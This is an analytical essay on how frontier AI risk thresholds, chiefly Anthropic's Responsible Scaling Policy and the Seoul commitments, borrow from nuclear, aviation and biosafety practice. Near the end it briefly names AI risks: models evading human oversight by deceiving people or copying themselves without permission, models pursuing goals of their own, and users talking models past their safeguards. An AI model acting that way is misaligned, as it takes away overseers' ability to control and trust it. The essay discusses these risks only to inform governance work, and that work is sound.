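# Safety Precedents from Nuclear Power, Aviation, Process Industries and Biosafety in the Drafting of Frontier AI Risk Thresholds

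## How safety limits are set, and what it means to borrow one

A safety limit is a rule about how much danger an activity may carry before the people running it must make it safer or stop. Regulators of nuclear reactors, airliners, chemical plants and laboratories have used such limits for decades. Some limits are probabilities, and others are grades of equipment and procedure. Since 2023, companies, governments and researchers have tried to write limits for frontier AI, meaning general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable existing ones. They are concerned about harms such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks on infrastructure and the loss of human control over AI systems. Many of them have borrowed from the older industries, taking anything from exact figures to single words.

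### Risk, tolerance and thresholds

Engineers define risk as the combination of a harm's likelihood and its severity. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), adopts this definition from the international standards bodies. The definition excludes benefits, which matter later, when somebody decides how much risk to accept.

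Risk tolerance is the amount of risk that a society, a regulator or a company is willing to bear. A risk threshold is a limit based on that tolerance, stated as a likelihood and severity of harm, above which an activity may not go ahead without further safety measures. Koessler and colleagues give the schematic example that the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause some amount of economic damage must not rise by more than some number of percentage points. The terms are not used consistently, and the US standards agency NIST uses "risk tolerances" for what others call thresholds. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, distinguish the two because they think society has to settle the tolerance first. They argue that where society has not done so, AI companies end up settling it for everyone.

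Most AI companies that have set limits have instead used capability thresholds, which trigger safety measures when a model reaches a specified ability, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen. Capability thresholds are more practical because a company can test a model's abilities before release, whereas estimating risk also requires knowing who would misuse the model, how often and with what success. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled but think companies can evaluate capability thresholds more reliably, so they recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. Without that step, a capability threshold doesn't show whether the risk at that point is acceptable.

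The broadest term is risk acceptance criteria, which covers any rule, numerical or not, for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Examples include a requirement that a plant use the best available technology, the consent of the people affected, and the British duty to reduce risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

Limits on deaths come in two forms. Individual risk is the yearly chance that a given person, such as someone living next to a plant, dies because of the activity. Societal risk is the chance of an event that kills many people. Multiplying individual risk by the number of people exposed gives the expected number of deaths a year, which roughly links the two. Solomon and Nelson (1982), in *An Evaluation of Alternative Safety Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, a note for the RAND Corporation, inferred from a large US government study of 1975 that reactor accidents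 gave each exposed person a 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ chance of early death per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). With about 15 million people exposed, that came to 0.003 early deaths a year from 100 reactors, or one death in roughly 330 years. The average would be the same if a thousand people died together every 330,000 years, but most people do not regard that as the same danger as deaths that come one at a time.

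### Reading an F–N curve

Engineers show that difference with an F–N curve. The horizontal axis gives a number of deaths, N. The vertical axis gives F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N people *or more*. Both scales usually go up in steps of ten. Because F counts every accident at least as bad as N, the curve can only fall or stay level from left to right. An invented plant with three possible accidents shows how to build one:

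| Deaths (N) | Yearly frequency of this accident | Yearly frequency of N or more deaths (F) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0111 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.0011 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

An F-N curve shows how often accidents at a plant kill at least a given number of people, for example ten or more about once in 900 years. A regulator can draw a limit line on the same graph and require the curve to stay below it.

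The slope of that line is a value judgement. Suppose the limit is 0.05 divided by N, so that an accident ten times as deadly must be ten times as rare. The limits for 1, 10 and 100 deaths are then 0.05, 0.005 and 0.0005, and the plant meets all three. If the limit is instead 0.05 divided by N squared, it stays at 0.05 for one death but falls to 0.0005 for ten and 0.000005 for a hundred, and the same plant fails the last two. Choosing the steeper line means judging one accident that kills a hundred people to be worse than a hundred accidents that kill one each.

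Nuclear engineers argued early over how strictly to limit large accidents. In 1967, F. R. Farmer of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority proposed a criterion that related an accident's frequency to the amount of radioactive iodine it released, as Hossein Nourbakhsh recounts in *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), a history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In its 1980 trial goals, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the expert body that advises the NRC, gave slightly more weight to accidents that kill many people. Solomon and Nelson objected that this was double counting if the analyst had already included the indirect harms of a large accident, such as evacuation and lost jobs. Their argument depends mostly on that condition, because those harms are hard to count. General Atomic, a reactor company, offered two limit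 lines for societal risk. At a frequency of one in 10,000 reactor-years, one line allowed 100 eventual cancer deaths and the other allowed 0.1, and no measurement could have settled which was right.

### Why every number needs a denominator

A probability in a safety limit is always expressed per unit of exposure, such as per person per year, per flight-hour, per reactor-year or per site-year, and means very little without that unit.

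In 1982 the NRC proposed that the likelihood of a large-scale core melt should normally be below one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) per reactor-year. That is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per reactor-hour. For a fleet of 100 reactors it is 10⁻² per year, or one melt a century on average. Aviation's best-known limit, for failures that would prevent a safe landing, is 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour. Per hour of operation, the aviation limit is about 11 times stricter, not 100,000 times stricter as a direct comparison of 10⁻⁴ with 10⁻⁹ would suggest. Even the hourly comparison is between different events, because a core melt may kill nobody if the containment holds.

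The choice of denominator also depends on what the drafter wants to compare. The Advisory Committee stated its 1980 societal limits in deaths per 10 billion kilowatt-hours, which allowed reactors to be compared with coal plants. It estimated that pollution from coal plants killed between 10 and 200 people for that much electricity, and its goal for reactors was two delayed cancer deaths. A large reactor running at full power for a year produces a little under 9 billion kilowatt-hours, so the goal is equivalent to about 1.7 deaths per reactor-year.

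Devices that sit idle until something goes wrong need another denominator, the demand, which is each occasion the device is called on. If a shutdown system fails once in every 1,000 demands and the plant calls on it once every ten years, it will fail when needed about once in 10,000 years. Per-demand failure rates like this one underlie the safety integrity levels (SILs) of industrial control systems.

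For AI, it is still open whether a limit should cover one model or the whole industry, and over what period. Koessler and colleagues illustrate accepted risk with a company that deploys a system and thereby raises by 0.01% the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon. Their example covers one system and gives no time period. To take hypothetical numbers, if ten companies each released five such systems a year, and each system added one chance in 10,000, the yearly total would be about one in 200, assuming the chances simply add up. The same numerical limit therefore allows much more total risk when it applies to each model than when it applies to the whole industry.

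### "How safe is safe enough?"

American reactor regulators worked for years without a number of this sort. They relied on pessimistic assumptions and layers of protection to judge that a plant posed "no undue risk". According to the NRC history, they did not directly address the question "how safe is safe enough?"

Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project and then on commercial reactors, did much to make the question one for calculation. *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969) asked what society was willing to pay for safety and looked for the answer in the record of accidental deaths. Starr argued that society had reached acceptable balances between the benefits and costs of technology by trial, error and correction, so the statistics should reveal the values people had been applying all along. At that stage he aimed to describe those values and did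 not propose a limit. The method's obvious weakness is that people may live with a hazard because they do not know about it or cannot escape it.

In 1973 the staff of the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, suggested that a serious reactor accident should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. The Advisory Committee proposed the same figure in 1976, but its limit was different because it defined a serious accident differently. The staff meant an accident that exceeded the radiation doses in the siting rules, while the Committee meant one with consequences like the crash of a mid-sized jet airliner. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the Committee pressed for quantitative goals, and the NRC adopted a trial policy in 1983 and a final one in 1986.

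In 1981 Starr, by then at the Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research body, proposed his own upper bound of about 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year, which he equated with the risks of routine living that people normally accept. He set the design target at 10⁻⁸, so that a plant designed to meet it should still fall under the bound if analysts had underestimated the risk. He also thought that utilities, to protect their investment, would often want more safety than the public demanded, leaving the NRC to cover what that incentive neglected, such as containment and remote siting.

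Two accounts of the lower figure repeat an error. Khlaaf and Myers West quote Starr as giving the target as 10⁻⁸ and, in brackets, as 0.1 deaths a year per million people, and the NRC history gives the same two figures. These disagree, because a yearly risk of 10⁻⁸ means 0.01 deaths per million people, while 0.1 deaths would be a risk of 10⁻⁷. Both accounts word the bracket almost identically, so the error probably comes from Starr's article. Solomon and Nelson, writing a year after that article, list the goal as 10⁻⁸ and note that it is 10,000 times below the upper limit, which is true only of 10⁻⁸. The target was therefore very likely one death a year per 100 million people, which makes the bracketed figure ten times too high.

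Solomon and Nelson feared that a gap that wide might mask any benefit of having a number at all. The Advisory Committee had set its goal and its limit for early death only a factor of five apart, at one and five in a million. The RAND survey covered about 90 criteria, and those for individual risk ranged from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴. Equally plausible reasons could support criteria that differed by orders of magnitude, and the same number could be reached for quite different reasons. A figure borrowed from this literature therefore means little without the reasoning behind it.

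Starr held that technologists in a democracy should measure risk but leave the choice of limit to others, and Khlaaf and Myers West use this against AI companies that set their own limits. Their criticism is fair, but the nuclear history is less clear-cut than they suggest. Industry groups, including Starr's institute, proposed many of the early numbers, and the NRC added a public process, with workshops and a comment period, before adopting any. Koessler and colleagues also consider regulators the most legitimate source of risk thresholds, but urge companies to start experimenting with them.

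### What a proposal can borrow

A drafter can borrow a number, a structure, a procedure or sometimes only a word from another industry. A number, such as a probability per year, is the hardest to transfer because it depends on its denominator, the event it counts and some way of estimating whether a plant or a model meets it. A structure is a set of bands or levels with different duties in each, like the British doctrine that sorts risks into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. It transfers more easily because a drafter can copy the bands without deciding where the boundaries lie. A procedure is a series of steps that somebody must carry out, such as writing a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Khlaaf and Myers West believe that AI developers have borrowed only the words "safety case" and "red-teaming" (testing a system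 by attacking it), without their engineering content.

Evidence that a proposal borrowed anything also varies in strength. The best evidence is a citation in the text. Koessler and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator for the 10⁻⁹ figure, which shows that they knew of it and wanted readers to compare. A statement by one of the drafters, in an interview or a later article, can supply what the text leaves out, though people do revise their reasons afterwards. Resemblance alone is weak evidence. Two documents may both have four levels, or both describe risk as "tolerable", because they draw on the same standards or on ordinary English. A later comparison by a critic or an admirer is no better as evidence of borrowing, however apt.

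Each of the following proposals has to answer on both counts, what it took and how well anyone can show it:

- September 2023: Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy, with AI Safety Levels that recall the biosafety levels of laboratories.
- From March 2024: researchers, and then Britain's AI Safety Institute, propose safety cases for frontier AI, a practice familiar from nuclear power and offshore oil.
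- May 2024: sixteen companies at the Seoul AI summit promise to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable".
- June 2024: Koessler and colleagues at GovAI propose risk thresholds and point to nuclear regulators.
- 2024 to 2026: California's legislature passes SB 1047, which the governor vetoes in September 2024, and then SB 53, which he signs a year later and which takes effect in January 2026.
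- Early 2025: a workshop linked to the Paris AI summit discusses the analogy with other industries and warns about it.
- July 2025: the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to define risk acceptance criteria.
- Across the period: various writers propose the one-in-a-billion aviation target, a nuclear-style limit on the odds of human extinction, and safety integrity levels for AI.

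## Biosafety levels and gain-of-function review as models for AI capability thresholds

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023, committed the company to having certain safeguards in place before it trained or released more capable models. The policy sorted those safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic (2023) wrote that the levels "are modeled loosely after the US government's biosafety level (BSL) standards" for handling dangerous biological materials. The passage links to Wikipedia's article on biosafety levels rather than the government's manual, so the policy probably draws on the general idea more than the details. Anthropic repeated the comparison in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, which it addressed to the British government, and again around the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, when it called the biosafety system "internationally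 recognized".

### From BSL-1 to BSL-4

A biosafety level is a set of laboratory practices, equipment and building features. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and National Institutes of Health (NIH) describe four levels in *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, a manual first issued in 1984 and revised for its sixth edition in 2020. The manual is guidance, but federal funders and inspectors rely on it heavily. The table pairs each level with the AI Safety Level (ASL) of the same number, as Anthropic defined it in 2023.

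| Level | Biological agents | Laboratory | AI models | Anthropic's safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Well-understood microbes that rarely make healthy adults ill, such as harmless strains of *E. coli* | Open bench, a sink for handwashing, basic good practice | Models that plainly pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program or a language model from 2018 | None |
| 2 | Agents of moderate hazard that cause human disease, such as *Salmonella* | Trained staff, restricted access during work, safety cabinets for procedures that may create aerosols | Models with early signs of dangerous capabilities, too unreliable to be useful in practice; Claude 2 in 2023 | Security against opportunistic attackers, tests for ASL-3 warning signs, usage policies, training to refuse harmful requests |
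| 3 | Agents that can cause serious or lethal disease when inhaled, such as the tuberculosis bacterium | Cabinets for all work with infectious material, two self-closing doors, air that flows inward | Models that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that show low-level autonomy | Security that should defeat most non-state attackers, strong misuse prevention, intensive expert red-teaming |
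| 4 | Exotic agents that often kill, usually with no vaccine or treatment, such as Marburg virus | Isolated zone, air-supplied suits or sealed cabinets, a shower on the way out | No definition yet | No definition yet |

Both ladders are cumulative, so each level adds to the one below. The rows line up less well than the numbering suggests, though. BSL-3 guards mainly against accidents, such as a worker inhaling a droplet or contaminated air leaking into a corridor. ASL-3 guards mainly against people who want the dangerous thing. They may be thieves after the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, or users trying to talk the model past its safeguards. (American laboratories have rules against the theft of pathogens too, but those belong to a separate programme for "select agents".)

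The last row is empty on the AI side because, as Anthropic explained, the higher ASLs would cover systems that nobody had built, whereas the highest biosafety level covers pathogens that already exist. The company compared the situation to "building the airplane while flying it" and promised to define each new level before it trained models at the level below.

Anthropic also divided each ASL into containment measures, which govern how the company stores a model, and deployment measures, which govern how people use it. Only the containment measures have a counterpart in biosafety levels, which cover work with pathogens inside a laboratory. Much of the risk from an AI model arises because its developer sells access to it.

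### How a laboratory chooses a level

The people running a laboratory choose a biosafety level by assessing both the agent and the planned procedures. They first consider how severe the disease is, how it spreads, how small a dose infects, and whether a vaccine or treatment exists. They then consider the procedures, since growing a virus in large volumes or spinning it in a centrifuge creates hazards that testing a blood sample doesn't. After choosing a level, they add precautions where the work calls for them, check that the staff have the necessary skills, and take the assessment to biosafety specialists and, for much of the riskier work, an institutional committee.

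A biosafety level applies to a particular procedure, so work with the same microbe can require different levels in the same building. The NIH places HIV in Risk Group 3, the second most dangerous of four classes of agent, but laboratories handle ordinary clinical samples at BSL-2 and move to BSL-3 when they concentrate the virus or grow it at industrial scale.

Anthropic explained in a footnote that "ASL-N" referred primarily to a set of safety measures, as BSL-N does, but that people could also speak loosely of an "ASL-3 model". In another, it allowed a model's level to fall if, for example, defences against biological attack improved, much as a good vaccine makes an agent less hazardous to work with. But Anthropic would not lower a model's level just because other companies had released equally dangerous models.

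The biosafety procedure does not require anyone to show that the yearly chance of an infection, an escape or a death is below some figure. Its numerical requirements for laboratories apply to equipment, such as filters that must trap at least 99.97% of particles of a standard test size. Unlike safety integrity levels, biosafety levels do not specify failure rates, so Anthropic could adopt the tiers and much of the vocabulary but not a probability threshold.

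Anthropic's 2023 policy gives numbers for severity and for test conditions, but not for likelihood. It defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by a model and impossible without it. It counted a model as ASL-3 if extra training costing less than 1% of the original could bring out the dangerous ability, and it set the threshold for autonomous replication at a 50% success rate on a list of tasks. For likelihood it used only phrases like "substantially increase the risk". Within weeks, Siméon Campos, a founder of the non-profit SaferAI, criticised the thresholds as underspecified in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023). He was right that likelihoods were missing, but it's less clear that Anthropic could have given anything better than a guess in 2023, and the biosafety model had never required them.

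### What the later versions kept

Anthropic kept the comparison with biosafety when it first rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, releasing version 2.0 in October 2024. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) promised a "more flexible and nuanced approach", and a repost of the announcement, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, described the ASLs as "Inspired by Biosafety Levels".

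The new version of Anthropic's policy moved closer to biosafety by using "ASL" to mean only a group of safeguards, as biosafety levels do, and no longer a class of models. New capability thresholds determined when a model needed stronger safeguards, which is roughly the role that assessing the agent plays in biology. The policy also replaced the laboratory word "containment" with "security". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) lists the two kinds of safeguard as Deployment Standards and Security Standards.

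In version 2.1 of its policy, released in March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define each safety level before reaching the previous one. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), it did so because capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". Biologists can rank most microbes roughly by how badly and how easily they infect people, but a model may become dangerous in unrelated ways and in any order. In version 2.2, for example, a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (the CBRN-3 threshold) needed both the security and the deployment standards of ASL-3. A model that could do all the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher needed the security standard but not the deployment standard. It also needed a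 written case that the company had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own.

Version 2.2 resembles biosafety practice in another way, though this may be a coincidence. Anthropic would treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below it. Laboratories similarly handle an unfamiliar microbe closely related to a BSL-4 agent at BSL-4 until they know enough to lower the level. Both rules put the burden of proof on whoever wants less protection. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025.

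Version 3.0, of February 2026, dropped most of what remained. Anthropic (2026) found preset capability levels "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had arrived before the trial ended. Microbiologists seldom have this problem with tuberculosis, because they have studied its effects on people for more than a century.

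Anthropic's other reasons were political. A government can require every laboratory to meet BSL-4, but one company can't make its competitors adopt ASL-4, and Anthropic thought the strongest safeguards might be impossible for any company to achieve alone. It cited RAND's judgment that protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers was not currently possible. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Anthropic replaced this commitment with plans that it expects to carry out whatever others do, and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry that it does not promise to follow alone.

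In an appendix on ASLs, Anthropic keeps the term mostly as a label for the safeguards it already maintains, such as its "ASL-3 protections". For future models, it now regards a fixed list of controls as "overly rigid" and prefers to state what a developer should be able to argue. For help with known types of chemical and biological weapon, for example, a developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic still gives no figure for "significantly". Version 3.0 introduced regular Risk Reports, which Anthropic describes as quantifying risk across its deployed models, but it set no numerical limit on that risk.

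### A threshold met on a forecast

Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, was still the latest version in mid-November. Its thresholds are more precise than those of 2023 and less like biosafety levels. The threshold for novel biological weapons assumes a team with something like millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates. A model reaches it if the team could use the model instead of having to recruit one of a few hundred specialists, and so make a weapon with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

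One way to meet Anthropic's threshold for automated research is for the company to "observe or expect" that AI capabilities are improving at double the earlier rate, with AI's own contribution to research as a plausible main cause. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, a ninefold combined gain. Doubling the rate fits two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

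On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which the company based its determination on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, the technical report for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had stated with some uncertainty that the model did not meet the threshold. Zinner argues that both statements can be true because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

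Laboratories work differently, because the biosafety level follows from the microbe and the work being done. A laboratory may not start work that requires BSL-4 until it has a BSL-4 facility. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, meeting the research threshold does not automatically require the company to stop. Anthropic has committed to delay its work if it has clear evidence of a significant lead, or if it has strong evidence that all its close competitors are managing the risk well and it has fallen short of them. Otherwise, it has promised to consider a pause.

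### Reviewing an experiment before it happens

Biosafety levels cover how to do dangerous work. The separate American rules on whether to do it at all look more like capability thresholds.

In 2011 two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it passed through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in influenza research. This was gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that give an organism new or stronger properties. It alarmed many people because H5N1 had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. In March 2012 the US government adopted a policy on "dual-use research of concern", its term for biological research whose results someone could directly misuse to cause serious harm.

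The 2012 policy combined two lists. The first contained 15 agents and toxins, including anthrax, plague, smallpox, Ebola and highly pathogenic bird flu. The second contained seven effects that an experiment might have:

- making the agent more harmful;
- defeating immunity or a vaccine;
- making the agent resist drugs or escape detection;
- helping it survive or spread;
- changing which hosts it can infect;
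- making a population more susceptible to it;
- recreating an extinct agent.

A federally funded project came under review when it involved an agent on the first list and reviewers could reasonably expect an effect on the second. They then decided whether it was research of concern and, if so, how to reduce the risk. The policy covered making plague bacteria resistant to antibiotics, but not doing the same to a common hospital bacterium. The first list also left out the virus that causes SARS, which had killed nearly 800 people less than a decade earlier.

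The list's limits soon became apparent. In October 2014, the White House paused new funding for certain gain-of-function work after a summer of accidents at federal laboratories, including a possible exposure of CDC staff to live anthrax. The pause covered projects likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals by the respiratory route. The NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a new framework.

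The 2017 framework applied to any "potential pandemic pathogen" that researchers expected to make more transmissible or more virulent, rather than to a list of agents. The term meant a pathogen likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death. A department panel judged each project against eight criteria, including whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method could answer the same question. Only a handful of projects went through this review. In January 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that the department had no standard for deciding what researchers could "reasonably anticipate", although the whole review depended on that phrase.

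In May 2024 the White House science office issued a single policy to replace the earlier federal policies on dual-use and pandemic pathogen research. It lengthened the list of covered agents, raised the number of experimental outcomes covered for ordinary dual-use research to nine, and put the most dangerous pandemic work in a second category with stricter federal review. It defined an outcome as "reasonably anticipated" if relevant experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood". The experts did not have to be confident that it would occur, though highly unlikely outcomes did not count, even if they were possible. This definition was the closest the government had come to stating a probability in twelve years of policymaking on this research.

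On 5 May 2025, a day before the new policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order on the safety of biological research. He ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in China, Iran and other countries with inadequate oversight, suspended it elsewhere until a replacement policy was ready, and gave the science office 120 days to write one. The order's definition returned to seven outcomes very close to those of 2012, with no list of agents. It also required the research to be capable of causing "significant societal consequences", but did not define the phrase. The NIH then asked its grantees to identify work that might be covered and suspended dozens of studies. The deadline passed in early September 2025 without a replacement policy.

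Under all these versions, if the work involves a certain kind of organism and experts expect a certain result, it must be reviewed before it goes ahead. Anthropic also describes its own commitments as "if-then", and CBRN-3 has similar parts: a kind of user, a result that the model would help that user reach, and safeguards that must follow. The wording is similarly vague, since "significantly help" is no more exact than "reasonably anticipated". One difference is that biologists have to predict the result of an experiment nobody has done, whereas an AI company can test a model during and after training. AI developers should therefore have the easier task, although Anthropic's experience with ambiguous tests suggests that the advantage is smaller than it sounds.

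The similarity to gain-of-function review should not be called borrowing. Where Anthropic named the model for its policy, it mentioned only biosafety levels, and the policy followed a more general idea of responsible scaling from ARC Evals, the testing group now called METR. A conditional rule is also an obvious way to regulate something that does not exist yet.

### One in a thousand or one in 33 billion

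The funding pause was an opportunity to set a numerical limit for laboratory work. In December 2014, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby published *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, which estimated the chance that experiments like Fouchier's would start a pandemic.

Their calculation had two main steps. They first took the record of accidental infections in American BSL-3 laboratories working with select agents, which showed four infections in at most 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory per year. They then multiplied this by the chance that one infected worker would set off a wide outbreak, which earlier modelling put between 5% and 60% for a transmissible flu virus:

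0.002 × 0.05 = 0.0001, and 0.002 × 0.6 = 0.0012

This gave a risk of roughly 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year. Lipsitch and Inglesby checked it against a second record, from one NIH institute's laboratories, which had three infections in 634,500 hours of work. At 2,000 hours per worker per year, that is about one infection per 100 full-time workers per year, and the same multiplication gives a risk of 0.05% to 0.6% per worker-year. They estimated that a pandemic of this kind could kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. At the upper ends of the death estimate and the per-laboratory risk, the expected toll is 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year.

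Fouchier replied in the same journal a few weeks later. He argued that average records were a poor guide to the risk at his own laboratory, which had stricter equipment than ordinary BSL-3, vaccinated its staff, and kept antiviral drugs and quarantine arrangements ready. He lowered the estimated infection rate for each of these measures and concluded that an infection from his work would spread onward less than once in about 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby answered that he had little data to support the size of these reductions.

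Their objection is reasonable, because multiplying several assumed reductions justifies a tiny number only if the safeguards fail independently, and one careless worker can defeat several at once. But Fouchier's point was also reasonable, since a handful of infections across very different laboratories is weak evidence about any one of them.

The two estimates differ by a factor of about 3 million to 30 million. If the government had applied the NRC's core-melt figure of one in 10,000 to the risk of a pandemic per laboratory-year, Fouchier's laboratory would have been at or above the limit according to his critics' estimate, but at less than one three-millionth of it according to his own.

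The US government did not then set a numerical limit. It commissioned an analysis from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which mostly compared altered viruses with their natural forms because the records of laboratory accidents were too poor to support reliable absolute figures. In May 2016 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, the government's expert panel, advised that some studies should not go ahead because their benefits could not justify their risks, and left that judgement to case-by-case review. The 2017 framework took the same approach. Poor data was only part of the difficulty, because even with an agreed probability, officials would still have had to decide how much pandemic risk to accept for a better flu vaccine.

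### How AI writers use the comparison

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the best-known AI text to cite gain-of-function research, took only the idea of a pause from it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, published the open letter in March 2023 to ask laboratories to stop training the most powerful systems for six months. The letter argued that society had paused other dangerous technologies before, and a footnote gave gain-of-function research and human cloning as examples. The American pause on gain-of-function research is a weaker precedent than it looks, because it applied only to federal funding for work on a few kinds of virus, and officials allowed some of the affected projects to resume before it ended.

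Biosecurity researchers have borrowed more of the substance of oversight for biological experiments. *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), by Jaspreet Pannu, Doni Bloomfield, Inglesby and colleagues, argued that decades of work on dual-use research could help evaluators decide which abilities to test for. It called on developers to concentrate on abilities that could lead to a pandemic and to test for them before release. The paper adopted a way of choosing which risks to focus on, but it did not use Inglesby's 2014 estimate as a limit.

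Concerns about AI have also influenced biosafety policy. The May 2024 policy encouraged, but did not require, institutions to oversee computer models that could help design dangerous pathogens.

The most obvious objection to all these comparisons is that model weights are harder to contain than pathogens. A laboratory's doors, filters and suits work because a pathogen has to pass through them to escape. A thief can copy a model's weights in full without removing the original, and the owner cannot recall the copy or be sure how many others exist. An escaped virus also copies itself, but it needs hosts, and vaccines and immunity can slow it. The objection applies more strongly to biosafety levels than to dual-use review, because the 2012 policy covered knowledge as well as organisms. During the H5N1 dispute, officials had worried about what the published papers would teach a stranger, which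 is much closer to the worry about a model that can teach a novice.

The other objection is that reviewers were often not independent of the work they reviewed. Under the dual-use policies, the scientist running a project usually decided first whether it needed review, followed by a committee at the same institution. The agencies that judged the risk often also funded the research. In 2017 the GAO found that the federal programme for select agents was not structurally independent of all the laboratories it oversaw, because the CDC and the Department of Agriculture ran both the programme and some of the laboratories.

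AI companies are in a similar position, with fewer outsiders involved. Anthropic's staff test its models, and its Responsible Scaling Officer approves the decisions that follow. Later versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy made external review somewhat more independent. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, the power to approve the external reviewers of the company's Risk Reports, though Anthropic still proposes them. Version 3.4 requires those reviewers to publish their findings, including any disagreement with the company.

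## The Seoul commitments and the British doctrine of tolerable risk

Anthropic wrote its Responsible Scaling Policy for itself, but on 21 May 2024, the first day of an AI summit in Seoul, it joined fifteen other companies in promising to set limits under a common text. The others included OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, China's Zhipu.ai and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. The text's key word was "intolerable", which British safety regulators had used as a technical term since the 1980s. Britain also co-hosted the summit, but neither fact establishes that the companies signed up to British safety doctrine.

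### What the companies promised

The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) consist of eight voluntary clauses. Under the second, each company sets thresholds at which a severe risk from one of its models, unless adequately mitigated, "would be deemed intolerable". The company then checks whether a model has crossed or is approaching a threshold. It should explain how it chose the thresholds, give specific examples of intolerable situations, and take input from "trusted actors", including its home government where appropriate.

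Companies can base a threshold on what a model can do, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place, the setting in which people use the model, or other factors. The main condition is that somebody should be able to tell whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic's capability thresholds qualify, and so would a threshold set as a yearly probability of a mass-casualty attack.

Under the fourth clause, a company whose model reaches a risk threshold may continue to develop and deploy it only if the company judges that the risk remaining after mitigation would stay below that threshold. If no mitigation can achieve this, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

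This is a strong promise, but the company chooses the threshold, estimates the remaining risk and decides whether that risk is below the threshold. A company could set its threshold far above anything its models will reach and keep the promise without changing what it does. The main protection against this is public disclosure. The signatories agreed to publish their safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in February 2025, and to publicly explain any later change of approach. They may still withhold information that is commercially sensitive or that would increase risk.

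On 22 May, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union adopted a parallel text, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They agreed to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify thresholds at which the risks of frontier AI "would be severe without appropriate mitigations", and hoped to have proposals before the French summit. They said severe risks could arise if a model helped non-state actors to make or use chemical or biological weapons, or if it evaded human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reported that China attended the session but did not join the agreement. Zhipu.ai, however, had signed the companies' text the day before. Koessler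 and colleagues reported that the OECD later surveyed experts and consulted the public about thresholds.

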